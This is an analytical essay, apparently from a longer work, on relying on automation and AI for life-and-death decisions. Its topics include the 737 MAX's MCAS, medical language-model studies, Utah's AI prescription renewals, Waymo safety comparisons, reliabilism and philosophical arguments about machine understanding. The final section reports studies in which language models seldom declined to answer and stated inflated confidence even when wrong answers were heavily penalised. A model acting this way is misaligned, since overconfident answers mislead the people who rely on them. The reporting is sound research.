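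The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when automation acts on a false reading. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor it was using read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down again and again, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the plane fell into the Java Sea. A similar failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

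The Lion Air pilots did not know MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. The night before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft and survived by switching off the motor that MCAS used. Regulators grounded the MAX. In the redesigned version, MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It also acts only once per event, with less force than the pilots can apply through the control column.

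Neither Überlingen nor the MAX is enough to show whether pilots should obey machines, because in both cases the problem was bad information that someone or something else could have corrected. The controller acted on it at Überlingen, and the software did on the MAX, even though the plane already had a second sensor that could have exposed the error.

### Language models and written cases

A language model can also look very good on medical cases without ever having been responsible for a patient. In a 2026 *Science* paper, Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 models on published cases and on the records of just under 80 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Given only the information recorded when the patients arrived, the model named the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in about two thirds of cases, while two experienced doctors who read the same records did so in roughly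 half. Other doctors scored the answers without knowing which were the model's.

This is strong evidence about diagnosis from a written record, and the model was already old when the study was published. But a nurse had questioned each patient and chosen what to write down, and the two doctors could not look at the patient or ask another question, as they normally would. All the patients were ill enough to be admitted to hospital, so the test could not measure how often the model would have raised a false alarm about someone who should have gone home. The model's answers also had no effect on anyone's care, so the test could not show whether using it would have helped patients. Brodeur and colleagues call for trials in live care.

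In a randomised study in *Nature Medicine* (2026), Bean and colleagues tested three language models on medical scenarios, both alone and in conversation with members of the public. Given a full description of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. When people used the same models to work out what was wrong, they identified a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and did no better than people without the models. They left out details that mattered and sometimes missed the right suggestion among several. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but only a test with human users can establish that.

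In January 2026 Utah began a trial that lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The state promised not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company while Doctronic keeps to the terms of a contract. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the safeguards, which include having doctors review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. A licensed clinician must already have prescribed the drug, and a renewal lasts at most 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

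Doctors still checked the AI's work in the first phase, although headlines described a machine that prescribes by itself. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. They may have disagreed with the other 9% out of caution or because renewal would have been dangerous, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which. The plan is to stop checking every case after 250 patients, which also seems too few. Even if none of them came to serious harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, which is far too high for a routine renewal.

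The evidence that helped persuade Utah to pilot AI prescription renewals came from a different task, urgent online consultations. In a company study from July 2025, the AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five of these consultations and a compatible treatment plan in 99%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Diagnosing a sore throat correctly doesn't show that the AI can decide whether someone who has taken a blood pressure drug for years should continue, which depends on things like kidney function and other medicines. *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah said the pilot had blindsided them.

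### Better than whom?

Every figure in this record is a comparison, and comparing the machine with something else can change the conclusion. Waymo mainly compares its cars with the average of all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The company defends this as the way to measure its effect on the roads as they are, which is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis.

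For a careful driver deciding whether to take a driverless taxi, the relevant comparison is with her own crash rate, not the average. Suppose a tenth of all miles are driven by people who crash eleven times as often as everyone else, including her. The average crash rate is then 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 times hers. A machine that halved the average would be no safer than she is. One that cut it by 82%, as Waymo reports for injury crashes, would crash 36% as often as she does, so she would be safer in the taxi. The real proportions are unknown, because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk or distracted.

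Researchers have compared Waymo's cars with people driving newer cars, which is a stricter test than comparing them with all drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower for Waymo than for all drivers, and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment. When it assesses a single crash, Waymo sometimes uses an even stricter standard, a fully attentive human driver. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who had run out from behind a vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Thubron reports the company's claim that its car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before the impact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14. That figure comes from the company's model,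 in which the human approaches at the same speed as the car, but a careful human might have driven more slowly outside a school at drop-off time.

Many patients never see a specialist, so comparing a medical AI only with the best specialists can understate its benefit. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI eye examination during a clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the first group had been examined, compared with only 22% of the second. At those rates, among 100 people with diabetic eye disease, a flawless specialist would see 22 and find 22 cases, while a program with 87% sensitivity would examine all 100 and find 87.

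The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) takes a similar approach to whether Doctronic's AI should need access to a patient's health record before it renews a prescription. It weighs the advantages of access against how much information American clinicians usually have when they make the same decision. This comparison is fair to patients who would otherwise run out of tablets, but it also makes the AI look better wherever care is worse. A state that judges AI only against a shortage of doctors has one less reason to end it.

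## The argument that reliability is enough

If a machine does better than the people who would otherwise decide, that seems a strong reason to use it. Often, though, nobody can say why it gave a particular answer. Many of the most accurate systems are opaque, which means that tracing how they produced an output does not explain it. Some philosophers hold that this need not stop us from relying on them. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

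1. Where lives are at stake, we should use whichever available procedure does the least harm.
2. Testing can establish how reliable a procedure is, without any explanation of how it works.
3. For some tasks, a tested AI system is more reliable than the people who would otherwise do them.
4. So we should rely on the AI system for those tasks, even if it is opaque.

Someone who accepts this argument can still value explanations. If two systems perform equally well and people can understand only one of them, a hospital may as well choose that one. The argument matters when the system people can understand is less accurate. Suppose an opaque program misses 20 of every 1,000 tumours and an understandable one misses 30. A hospital that insists on the understandable program has to explain how being able to understand it benefits the ten additional patients whose tumours it misses.

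### Treatments that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this view in 2019 by comparing AI with the rest of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients would have been worse off if doctors had waited for an explanation.

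Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on explanations that turned out to be wrong. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many experts expected to protect them. They developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

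London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know nearly all the causes involved. Medical knowledge has far more gaps, so a well-run trial is often better evidence than the theory behind it. He adds that an experienced doctor's judgement is opaque too, because she may not know which details influenced her, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones she acted on.

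Aspirin shows that a treatment can deserve our reliance without an explanation, and radical mastectomy shows that a plausible explanation is not enough. Explanations are still useful, however. The pharmacologist John Vane's discovery in 1971 that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins explained both its effect on pain and the damage it can do to the stomach. The comparison between drugs and AI is also imperfect. Aspirin is the same molecule everywhere, so an old trial is still informative, but the maker of an AI system may change it every few months, and even an unchanged system can perform worse on different patients. An opaque system therefore needs repeated testing, which London accepts.

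### What counts as evidence of reliability

The idea that testing can stand in for explanation has a counterpart in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Reliabilism, a theory that Alvin Goldman developed from the 1970s onwards, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert bird-watcher both see a pink-spotted flycatcher and correctly believe that it is one. The novice is guessing, but the expert's belief is justified, even though she couldn't describe what went on in her brain when she recognised the bird. Smart and colleagues think that the output of a well-trained neural network can justify a belief in the same way.

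*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the theory to medical AI under the name of computational reliabilism. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) sets out its current form, in which a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system produced it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. Durán calls the evidence for this "reliability indicators". Technical indicators include error rates and checks against earlier patients' records. Scientific ones include whether experts in the field helped to build the system and whether it draws on established knowledge. Social ones include whether other researchers have examined, repeated and disputed the results.

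Durán's main medical example is BenevolentAI, a drug discovery system that early in the COVID-19 pandemic pointed researchers to baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Other scientists objected that the drug might weaken patients' defences against viruses such as herpes, and the team advised caution for the patients most at risk. Randomised trials later found that baricitinib reduces deaths among people in hospital with COVID-19. The algorithm had found a good candidate, but the trials justified giving the drug to patients. A single success is also weak evidence of how often the algorithm's suggestions are right.

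Durán uses a notorious face classifier to argue that a high test score is not enough. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without a criminal conviction, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network reached an AUC of 0.954. (Durán reads this as about 95% accuracy, but an AUC is not the share of correct answers.) When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, it did no better than chance, so it had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán objects that no established knowledge connects crime with the curve of a person's mouth, so even a high score gives no reason to believe that the man in a photograph is a criminal.

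Someone who cares only about testing could also reject the classifier. Wu and Zhang tested whether it could separate two collections of photographs, which is a different task from identifying who has committed a crime. The asthma rule had a similar fault, since it correctly answered one question but was dangerous when used to answer another. But a person has to notice the mismatch, and that takes knowledge of the subject. The premise about testing is therefore true only if "testing" includes judging whether the test fits the decision.

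Durán's standard of "most of the time" is also far too low where lives are at stake. A program that chooses the wrong dose of chemotherapy for one patient in a hundred would meet it. How reliable a system must be depends on what its errors do to people, as Rudner argued about accepting hypotheses. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, admit that a system can misdiagnose a patient's cancer and still count as reliable. They also admit that users will seldom have all the relevant indicators, so the few they do have may carry too much weight.

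Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations often fail to provide what people want from them. A common way to explain an opaque program is to run a second program that estimates which features mattered, such as the size or colour of a mole. The second program may be wrong about the first, and checking it with a third raises the same problem again. This warning is fair, but it doesn't apply to models like Caruana's, which people can read directly. It is also hard for a reliabilist to defend, because if tests can justify believing an opaque diagnosis, they can justify believing an opaque explanation too. Researchers could change the feature cited in the explanation and see whether the diagnosis changes.

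### Formulas against experts

The evidence that machines can be more reliable than people is much older than today's AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about whether a clinician should weigh the facts about a person in her head or somebody should put them into a formula. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods, on questions such as how students would do in training or which prisoners would break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

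In 2000, Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies comparing formulas with clinicians. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%. In many studies the two performed about equally well, but a formula is usually cheaper.

In 1972, Hillel Einhorn published a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was usually fatal at the time. Pathologists looked at biopsies from 193 patients, scored each biopsy on nine features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their nine scores did predict survival to some extent. So the pathologists could recognise features that mattered, but they were poor at combining them into an overall judgement.

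This research supports the premise that machines sometimes do better than people, but it does not show that *opaque* machines do better than readable ones. Most of Meehl's formulas were short sums that anybody could check by hand. Buijsman (2026) reports in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that studies have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Neural networks have largely displaced older methods for reading scans, so a stroke unit may have no good readable alternative. But a hospital that wants predictions from age, blood pressure and a few laboratory results quite possibly has one, and in that case the argument gives it no reason to buy the opaque system.

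Meehl also described a case in which one should drop the formula. Suppose a professor goes to the cinema on nine Tuesdays out of ten, and this Tuesday we hear that he has broken his leg. We should no longer put the probability that he will go at 90%. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data, but a person can see at once that a broken leg matters. However, people who are allowed to make exceptions tend to make too many. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula usually did worse than if they had always followed it.

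### Reliable at which task?

London would let an opaque system do only the specific task for which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Its developers should test it on varied data, find out where it fails, and then compare it with current care in a prospective trial that measures outcomes that matter to patients. Its users should keep auditing it afterwards. Many systems in use do not meet this standard. For example, the four-system study of Epic's second sepsis model could not show whether the model's alarms saved lives.

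Even the task is difficult to define, because we can describe the process behind any output broadly or narrowly, and each description may come with a different error rate. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised it as an objection to reliabilism in 1998. Suppose the sepsis model gives a low score to a woman with leukaemia. Her doctor could judge the score by the model's record in all hospitals, in this hospital, or among this hospital's leukaemia patients. The last group resembles her most but is also the smallest. If one patient in a hundred has leukaemia, a hospital would need to follow about three million patients to find the 30,000 needed, by the rule of three, to show a failure rate below one in 10,000.

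No hospital will ever have that many patients. If the doctor understood how the model worked, she might have a reason to think that its good results in other patients would carry over to this one. An engineer who knows why a bridge stands doesn't have to test it separately under every kind of lorry. Without that understanding, anyone who relies on an opaque system is always guessing that the new case is like the old ones. The guess is often reasonable, and doctors make it about drugs all the time, but it leaves a gap in the claim that testing alone is enough.

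London's limit also rules out relying on a chatbot for whatever a patient asks. Utah allowed Doctronic only to renew existing prescriptions, which is the right kind of restriction. But renewing 192 different drugs is arguably many tasks, and a good record with blood pressure tablets does not establish much about the system's reliability with antidepressants.

### Justified belief and justified action

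Smart and colleagues accept that a reliable system can justify a belief, but deny that this justifies acting on the belief when the consequences for somebody are grave. Their example is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in American courts on the risk that they will offend again. A defendant cannot challenge the score or tell the program about extenuating circumstances. The program can estimate how often people with similar records return to crime, but it cannot explain why this defendant would. Smart and colleagues argue that a morally justified decision must be open to challenge and that somebody must be accountable for it, and reliability provides neither of these.

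Durán and Jongsma agree that reliable knowledge is "necessary but not sufficient" to justify what a doctor does. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, their critics Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find this acknowledgement helpful but still see reasons to fear such algorithms.

A defender can reply that the argument rests not only on a theory of belief but also on the moral premise that we should use the procedure that does the least harm. Tests only help us find out which procedure that is. The disagreement is then about whether harm is all that counts. People may owe a patient reasons, or a hearing, even when these would not improve her chances, and someone who believes this will reject the premise.

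The premise is doubtful even if only harm counts, because total harm doesn't show who suffers it. Suppose one system for sorting emergency patients wrongly sends home 10 out of 10,000, who then die, and every patient runs the same risk. A second system makes only 8 fatal mistakes with the same patients, all of them among 100 people with a rare blood disorder. It does less harm overall, but those 100 people face an 8% risk of death, compared with 0.1% under the first system. Choosing the second system because it causes fewer deaths is a contestable moral choice that a reliability test can't settle.

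The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 against treating interpretability as a general requirement. As Buijsman reports her view, a hospital can detect discrimination by counting errors group by group, without understanding the system, and developers can correct it by methods that leave the model opaque. This works for any group that somebody thinks to check, but the pneumonia researchers were worried about the groups they had not thought of.

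Smart and colleagues would let hospitals and courts keep some opaque models. They propose a moral "wrapper" of human procedures around the model that let people challenge a result and find out who answers for it. A stroke unit can provide much of this without explaining its software, because a doctor who doubts an all-clear can look at the images herself or order another scan. This is harder with COMPAS, because nobody can check today whether a prisoner will commit a crime next year. The most useful way to challenge his score is therefore to attack the reasoning behind it, which is hidden.

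### The people between the output and the patient

Buijsman criticises the argument by its own standard, which is what happens to patients. When a person makes the final decision, the result depends on more than the system's accuracy.

Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of scans and a program is right about 90%, and that their errors are independent. Both are right about 72% of the scans and both are wrong about 2%. They disagree on the other 26%, made up of 18% where the program is right and 8% where the doctor is. Accuracy stays at 80% if she always keeps to her own opinion, rises to 90% if she always follows the program, and is 85% (72 + 9 + 4) if she tosses a coin whenever they disagree.

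To beat the program, she must be able to tell when it is wrong. If she catches half of the errors that she could correct, she gains 4 points. But she loses that gain if she also overrules the program in about 22% of the cases where it is right and she is wrong (4 of 18 points). In experiments, people often ignore good advice from a machine and follow bad advice, so patients may lose much of the benefit of a program's accuracy.

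Buijsman thinks giving reasons would help. A doctor who can see why the program flagged a scan can check whether the reason holds, which takes less effort than starting afresh. The evidence is still thin. He acknowledges that the usual explanations, such as a list of the features that counted most, have made little or no difference to how well people perform. He argues that those explanations didn't help people understand the system, so the experiments can't show what understanding would do. He also cites a few studies in which explanations designed for the task did reduce blind reliance. Those results are encouraging, but they don't help a hospital whose software offers only the usual explanations.

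Buijsman also argues that explanations help people to correct a system over time. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. The cause of that mistake is easy to guess, but the causes of others are much less obvious, and developers can often do little except retrain the system on different data. After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators could trace the fault through the software, and Boeing could rewrite the rules responsible. If the software had been a neural network that nobody understood, engineers could have retrained it, but only long testing would have shown whether the fault was gone. Buijsman grants that this benefit may be partly "wishful thinking", because even developers who know why a network fails often cannot fix that fault alone.

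He also concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results, despite all these difficulties, than a less accurate process that people can explain, there is no objection to it based on outcomes. But he doubts this will happen often where people have to accept or reject the system's answer. He would rather give opaque systems other work, such as suggesting which tests a doctor should order.

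Given that concession, the outcome-based part of his case becomes a demand for better tests. The premise that AI is sometimes more reliable should rest on a comparison of whole arrangements, such as doctors who use the program and doctors who work without it. The trials that London proposes would make this comparison, and the Houston trial did so by measuring how long patients waited for surgery. Buijsman's point about final decisions also doesn't apply where the system acts without a person reviewing its output, as in a driverless taxi, though his point about correcting mistakes still does, as the school buses in Austin suggest.

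### Reliance without trust

Laws and guidelines often call for "trustworthy AI", but philosophers disagree about whether that makes sense. Much of the debate goes back to Annette Baier's essay "Trust and Antitrust" (1986). In her account, trusting people means relying on their good will, which is different from relying on their habits. Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, Baier observed, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Later writers have proposed other ingredients of trust, such as a commitment to do what the other person is counting on. Durán and Pozzi sum up the common ground as reliance plus an "extra factor".

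Joshua Hatherley and Mark Ryan, both writing in 2020, deny that AI can supply this factor. Hatherley argues that relying on someone means predicting what they will do, while trusting them means judging that they *ought* to do it. Because a program has no obligations, he considers the pursuit of trustworthy AI a conceptual mistake. Ryan compares several accounts of trust. AI does not qualify under those that require good will or moral responsibility. It does qualify if trust is only a calculation that something will probably perform, but Ryan thinks this is just reliance, so he prefers the term "reliable AI".

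Their critics look for a kind of trust that suits machines, and Durán and Pozzi survey several attempts. Georg Starke and colleagues credit AI with a minimal form of agency. They compare it with a type of key in Berlin that could not be removed until the door was locked, so the key helped enforce the rule that the door be locked. But a key is not responsible for a burglary, and such minimal agency seems too little to support the expectations that make betrayal possible. Philip Nickel more convincingly proposes that when a doctor lets a program settle a question she used to settle herself, she expects it to work as it should, and its designers are obliged to make sure it does. Margit Sutrop concludes that in such cases we are really trusting the designers.

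The disagreement over what trust means does not affect whether a hospital should start using a particular system. Everyone in the debate wants the system to be reliable first, and calling a stroke program trustworthy does not make it better at detecting clots. The choice of words may matter more after something has gone wrong, because companies could escape liability by blaming the supposed autonomy of their products, as the computer scientist Joanna Bryson warns. Hatherley, Nickel and Sutrop define trust differently, but a patient who accepted any of their views would complain to people rather than to the software.

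Users of a medical AI also have to decide when to stop checking it. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues define a simple form of trust as relying on something without monitoring it. By that definition, Utah will trust Doctronic's system when doctors stop reviewing every renewal after 250 patients. Durán and Pozzi object that this may still be mere reliance, because people rely on many things that they don't monitor. Either way, stopping the checks is riskier with a program than with a good doctor. Patients can stop watching a surgeon partly because she cares how the operation goes and may admit it if her hands begin to shake. A prescription program has no such concern for patients, so its users have to keep checking it in case an update makes it worse.

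## The argument that AI does not understand what is at stake

People who judge systems by their reliability think a prescription program's lack of concern for patients only means that humans must keep checking it. Others think this lack of concern rules the program out of some decisions altogether, because it doesn't understand what is at stake. Whether they are right depends partly on what "understand" means, and people often use the word differently when they talk about AI.

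### Four kinds of understanding

Suppose an 82-year-old woman with pneumonia is struggling to breathe, and her doctors must decide tonight whether to put her on a ventilator. The day before, a nurse wrote in the patient's notes that her sister had spent her last month on a ventilator and that the patient would hate to die the same way.

Understanding her case could mean using the words correctly, for example by summarising her notes and answering questions about them. It could mean knowing causes, such as why her oxygen is falling and what a ventilator would do about it. The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective lacked this kind of understanding. It could also mean recognising which considerations matter, such as seeing that the remark about the sister might settle the question, even though there is no rule to look for sisters. Finally, it could mean caring what happens to her.

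A person can have some of these without the others. A medical student may know all the causes but overlook the nurse's note, and a grandson may care desperately but know nothing about lungs. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, observe that image recognition systems appear to have some understanding of objects, and language models some understanding of language. This can be true even if the systems don't care about anything.

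### Computers that "don't give a damn"

The American philosopher John Haugeland thought that the other kinds of understanding also depend on caring. In a 1979 essay, "Understanding Natural Language", he discussed a person who left a raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet. Grammar doesn't settle whether "it" is the raincoat or the bathtub, but anyone familiar with both knows at once. Language models now handle such sentences easily, so this kind of example no longer counts against computers. But Haugeland also argued that much of what people say concerns things like shame, loyalty and the fear of death, and that only someone whose own life can go well or badly can follow it. Computers have no such life, and he wrote that the trouble with them is that they "don't give a damn".

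Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger’s Bots* (2023) applies this to life-and-death decisions. Haugeland drew on Martin Heidegger, who held that people make sense of things through their own possibilities, knowing that those possibilities will end. A driver brakes when somebody steps into the road because that person now matters to what she is doing, and she would be horribly aware of the result if she didn't brake. The essay argues that a computer is indifferent even to where its next hour of electricity will come from. It concedes that driverless cars brake for obstacles, and that their apparent responsibility is useful even if it is an illusion.

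Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, reads Haugeland as holding a "transformative" view, in which care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible at all. On this reading, Haugeland rejects "additive" theories, which treat caring as an extra component that engineers might one day add to a machine that already understands words and causes. If the transformative view is right, a program that answered every question about the woman with pneumonia correctly, but without caring, would not understand her case. This reading makes Haugeland's claim much stronger but also harder to test, because no set of correct answers could count against it.

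### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher who built on Haugeland's work, called what computers do "reckoning", meaning calculation with representations of the world. He contrasted it with judgment, which he defined in a 2019 book as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he says that if the coffee cup on his desk seemed to leap two inches into the air, he would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had bumped the desk, because he judges his perceptions against a world in which cups don't leap. He thinks a system can judge its perceptions this way only if it cares about getting the world right and is itself vulnerable to real threats.

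Smith also points out that people entrust children to adults because no list of instructions covers everything that matters. A child who has let a disaster happen may truthfully protest that he did everything he was told.

In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes Smith on the two things that terrified him. One was that people would rely on reckoning where a situation needs judgment. The other was that, impressed by reckoning, they would come to expect less than judgment from one another. Mitchell shares the first fear and thinks developers still haven't begun to work out how to build judgment.

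However, part of what Smith describes doesn't seem to need caring. The redesigned software on the Boeing 737 MAX compares two sensors and treats a strange reading as a possible mistake, roughly as Smith did with the coffee cup, and it cares no more than the old version did. But engineers had to foresee that particular mistake, whereas Smith could have been suspicious of many things that nobody had listed.

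### The tasks Weizenbaum would withhold

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, reached a similar position after watching people use his own program. ELIZA, which he published in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns of words and turning a user's statements into questions. People confided in it nonetheless, and some psychiatrists hoped that such programs could treat patients. This appalled Weizenbaum, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that we shouldn't give computers certain tasks, such as the work of psychiatrists and judges, even if computers can do them.

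He argued that nobody knows how to make a computer wise, so for now nobody should give computers tasks that demand wisdom. That reason would no longer apply if somebody found out how to make them wise. He also granted that a computer might reach the correct decision in some cases, but objected that it would do so on a basis that no human being should accept. This objection would hold even if computers improved, because it doesn't depend on their making mistakes.

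### Two versions of the argument

Weizenbaum's reasons belong to two different arguments, which people often run together. The performance version predicts errors:

1. Some life-and-death decisions depend on unusual features that nobody foresaw when building or testing the system.
2. Dealing well with such features requires an understanding of what is at stake.
3. AI systems lack this understanding.
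4. So they will make grave errors in unusual cases, however good their average record is.

The constitutive version concerns what judgement consists of:

1. Some decisions about people's lives call for judgement, and not only for a correct result.
2. Caring about what happens, and taking responsibility for it, are part of what judgement is.
3. AI systems do neither.
4. So even flawless output from an AI system would not be judgement, and people should not leave these decisions to it.

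Tests can support or undermine the performance version of the argument, but even if it is true, it may not be enough to reject a system. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is unusual. Doctors get 10% of the unusual cases and 2% of the ordinary ones wrong, while a machine gets half of the unusual cases but only 1% of the ordinary ones wrong. In 100,000 cases, the doctors make 10 + 1,998 = 2,008 errors and the machine makes 50 + 999 = 1,049, about half as many. For the doctors to be the better choice, an error in an unusual case would have to be more than about 25 times as bad as an error in an ordinary one (999 / 40). A mistaken response to a false warning of nuclear attack, like the one the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved in 1983, would easily be that bad, but a missed fracture probably wouldn't.

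No error rate bears on the constitutive version, so it has to be tested on cases where our moral views are fairly settled.

### A defibrillator, two surgeons and a frightened patient

An automated external defibrillator analyses a collapsed person's heart rhythm through pads on the chest. If it detects a rhythm that a shock can correct, a fully automatic model delivers the shock without anyone pressing a button. The device understands nothing in any of the four ways, but hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to remove defibrillators from railway stations.

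The performance version can allow for this, because the device answers one narrow question and leaves the unexpected to bystanders. This is harder to square with the constitutive version, whose best answer is that people exercised the judgement in advance, when they designed the device and decided where to put it, since nearly everyone whose heart has stopped would want the shock. The exception is someone who has refused resuscitation, whom the device would shock even if a nurse who knew his wishes would not. But if people can exercise judgement in advance about cardiac arrest, they may be able to do so about other emergencies, and it isn't obvious which ones they couldn't.

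Suppose a brilliant surgeon doesn't care whether her patients live and operates only because she enjoys difficult problems. Another surgeon is devoted to his patients but has clumsy hands and a poor memory for anatomy. Almost anyone with a burst aorta would choose the first surgeon. So caring is not enough for good surgery, and may not even be necessary.

This weakens the argument but does not quite defeat it. A patient might want the indifferent surgeon to do the operation but not to decide whether a frail man of 90 should have one, because that decision depends partly on his own hopes and fears. The indifferent surgeon also differs from a machine in that she knows what death is, could lose her licence and might one day come to care. If the devoted surgeon really cared about his patients, he would find out how often they died and stop operating. Caring gives people a reason to look for their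 own mistakes and to hand over cases that are beyond them. If that is what caring is for, something else might do the same job, and researchers can test whether a machine becomes more careful when mistakes would do more harm.

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot the night before brain surgery. It replies that she seems less afraid of dying than of waking up and not recognising her children, and she realises that this is right. The chatbot has used words correctly and perhaps identified what matters most to her. This counts against the performance version only if the insight would affect what the chatbot recommends. It might describe her fear perfectly and still rank treatments only by years of survival. For the constitutive version, an accurate description proves little, since a con artist can describe fear accurately too.

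### Is understanding what it does?

One reply to both versions is that understanding consists in what a system can do. If a program can explain a case, predict what would change it, notice the odd detail and adjust its advice, there may be nothing more to understanding. The classic objection is John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), in which a man who speaks no Chinese follows a rulebook so well that his written answers convince Chinese speakers outside, though he understands none of them. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that large language models fatally undermine this objection. That may be right about understanding words, but it doesn't answer Haugeland's complaint, which was about caring. A program could understand Chinese and still not care what happens to the people who speak it.

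A second reply is that detachment often helps. Surgeons generally avoid operating on their own children, and a medic sorting casualties has to walk past people begging for help. Smith agreed up to a point, which is why his definition of judgment includes "dispassionate". Mitchell reports that he wanted a "dispassionate passion", a commitment to the world that doesn't take sides. A machine can be free of panic and favouritism without any such commitment. Whether it also needs the commitment depends on what the commitment adds, which under the performance version of the argument must be visible in the machine's decisions.

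People also fail to care. A doctor at the end of a night shift may only want to go home. Smith described judgment as an ideal that human thinking should aspire to, so it is unfair to compare a real machine with that ideal when the alternative is a tired doctor. A supporter of the constitutive version can say that the doctor still has the capacity to care, so it makes sense to blame her, but not a machine, for failing to. This difference is real, but it does not help a patient who dies because the doctor did not care. It matters more if the patient was entitled to something besides a good outcome, such as a decision by someone who could give reasons for it.

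### Do models become more careful when errors cost more?

A doctor who understands that a mistake could kill will say "I don't know" more readily than she would when little is at stake. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do the same in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* A model gained one point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one, and scored nothing for declining to answer. The prompt set λ at values up to 100. By the same reasoning as for transferring the stroke patient, the model should answer only if its probability of being right is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is about 91% for a penalty of 10 and about 99% for a penalty of 100.

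The models almost never declined to answer. On a set of extremely hard exam questions, with penalties of 10 or more, the ten models' average stated confidence ranged from 51% to 94%. They made the choice the rule prescribed for their stated confidence in only 12% to 62% of cases. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

This supports the performance version, because a kind of indifference to consequences led to avoidable losses. But losing points in a prompt is not like harming a patient, and many of the models were small or are now out of date. The models' stated confidence was also far too high. Even so, every model's losses shrank when the researchers used that same confidence to apply the threshold rule from outside, with a few lines of code that supplied some of the caution the models lacked.

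Training can also make models somewhat more sensitive to the stakes. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found leading models "effectively penalty-blind", then trained models with different penalties for wrong answers. The trained models declined to answer more often when the penalty was higher. However, training a separate model for each penalty worked better than training a single model to adjust to all of them. A hospital needs the single model because the stakes change from one patient to the next, as when one asks about a sore throat and another about chest pain.

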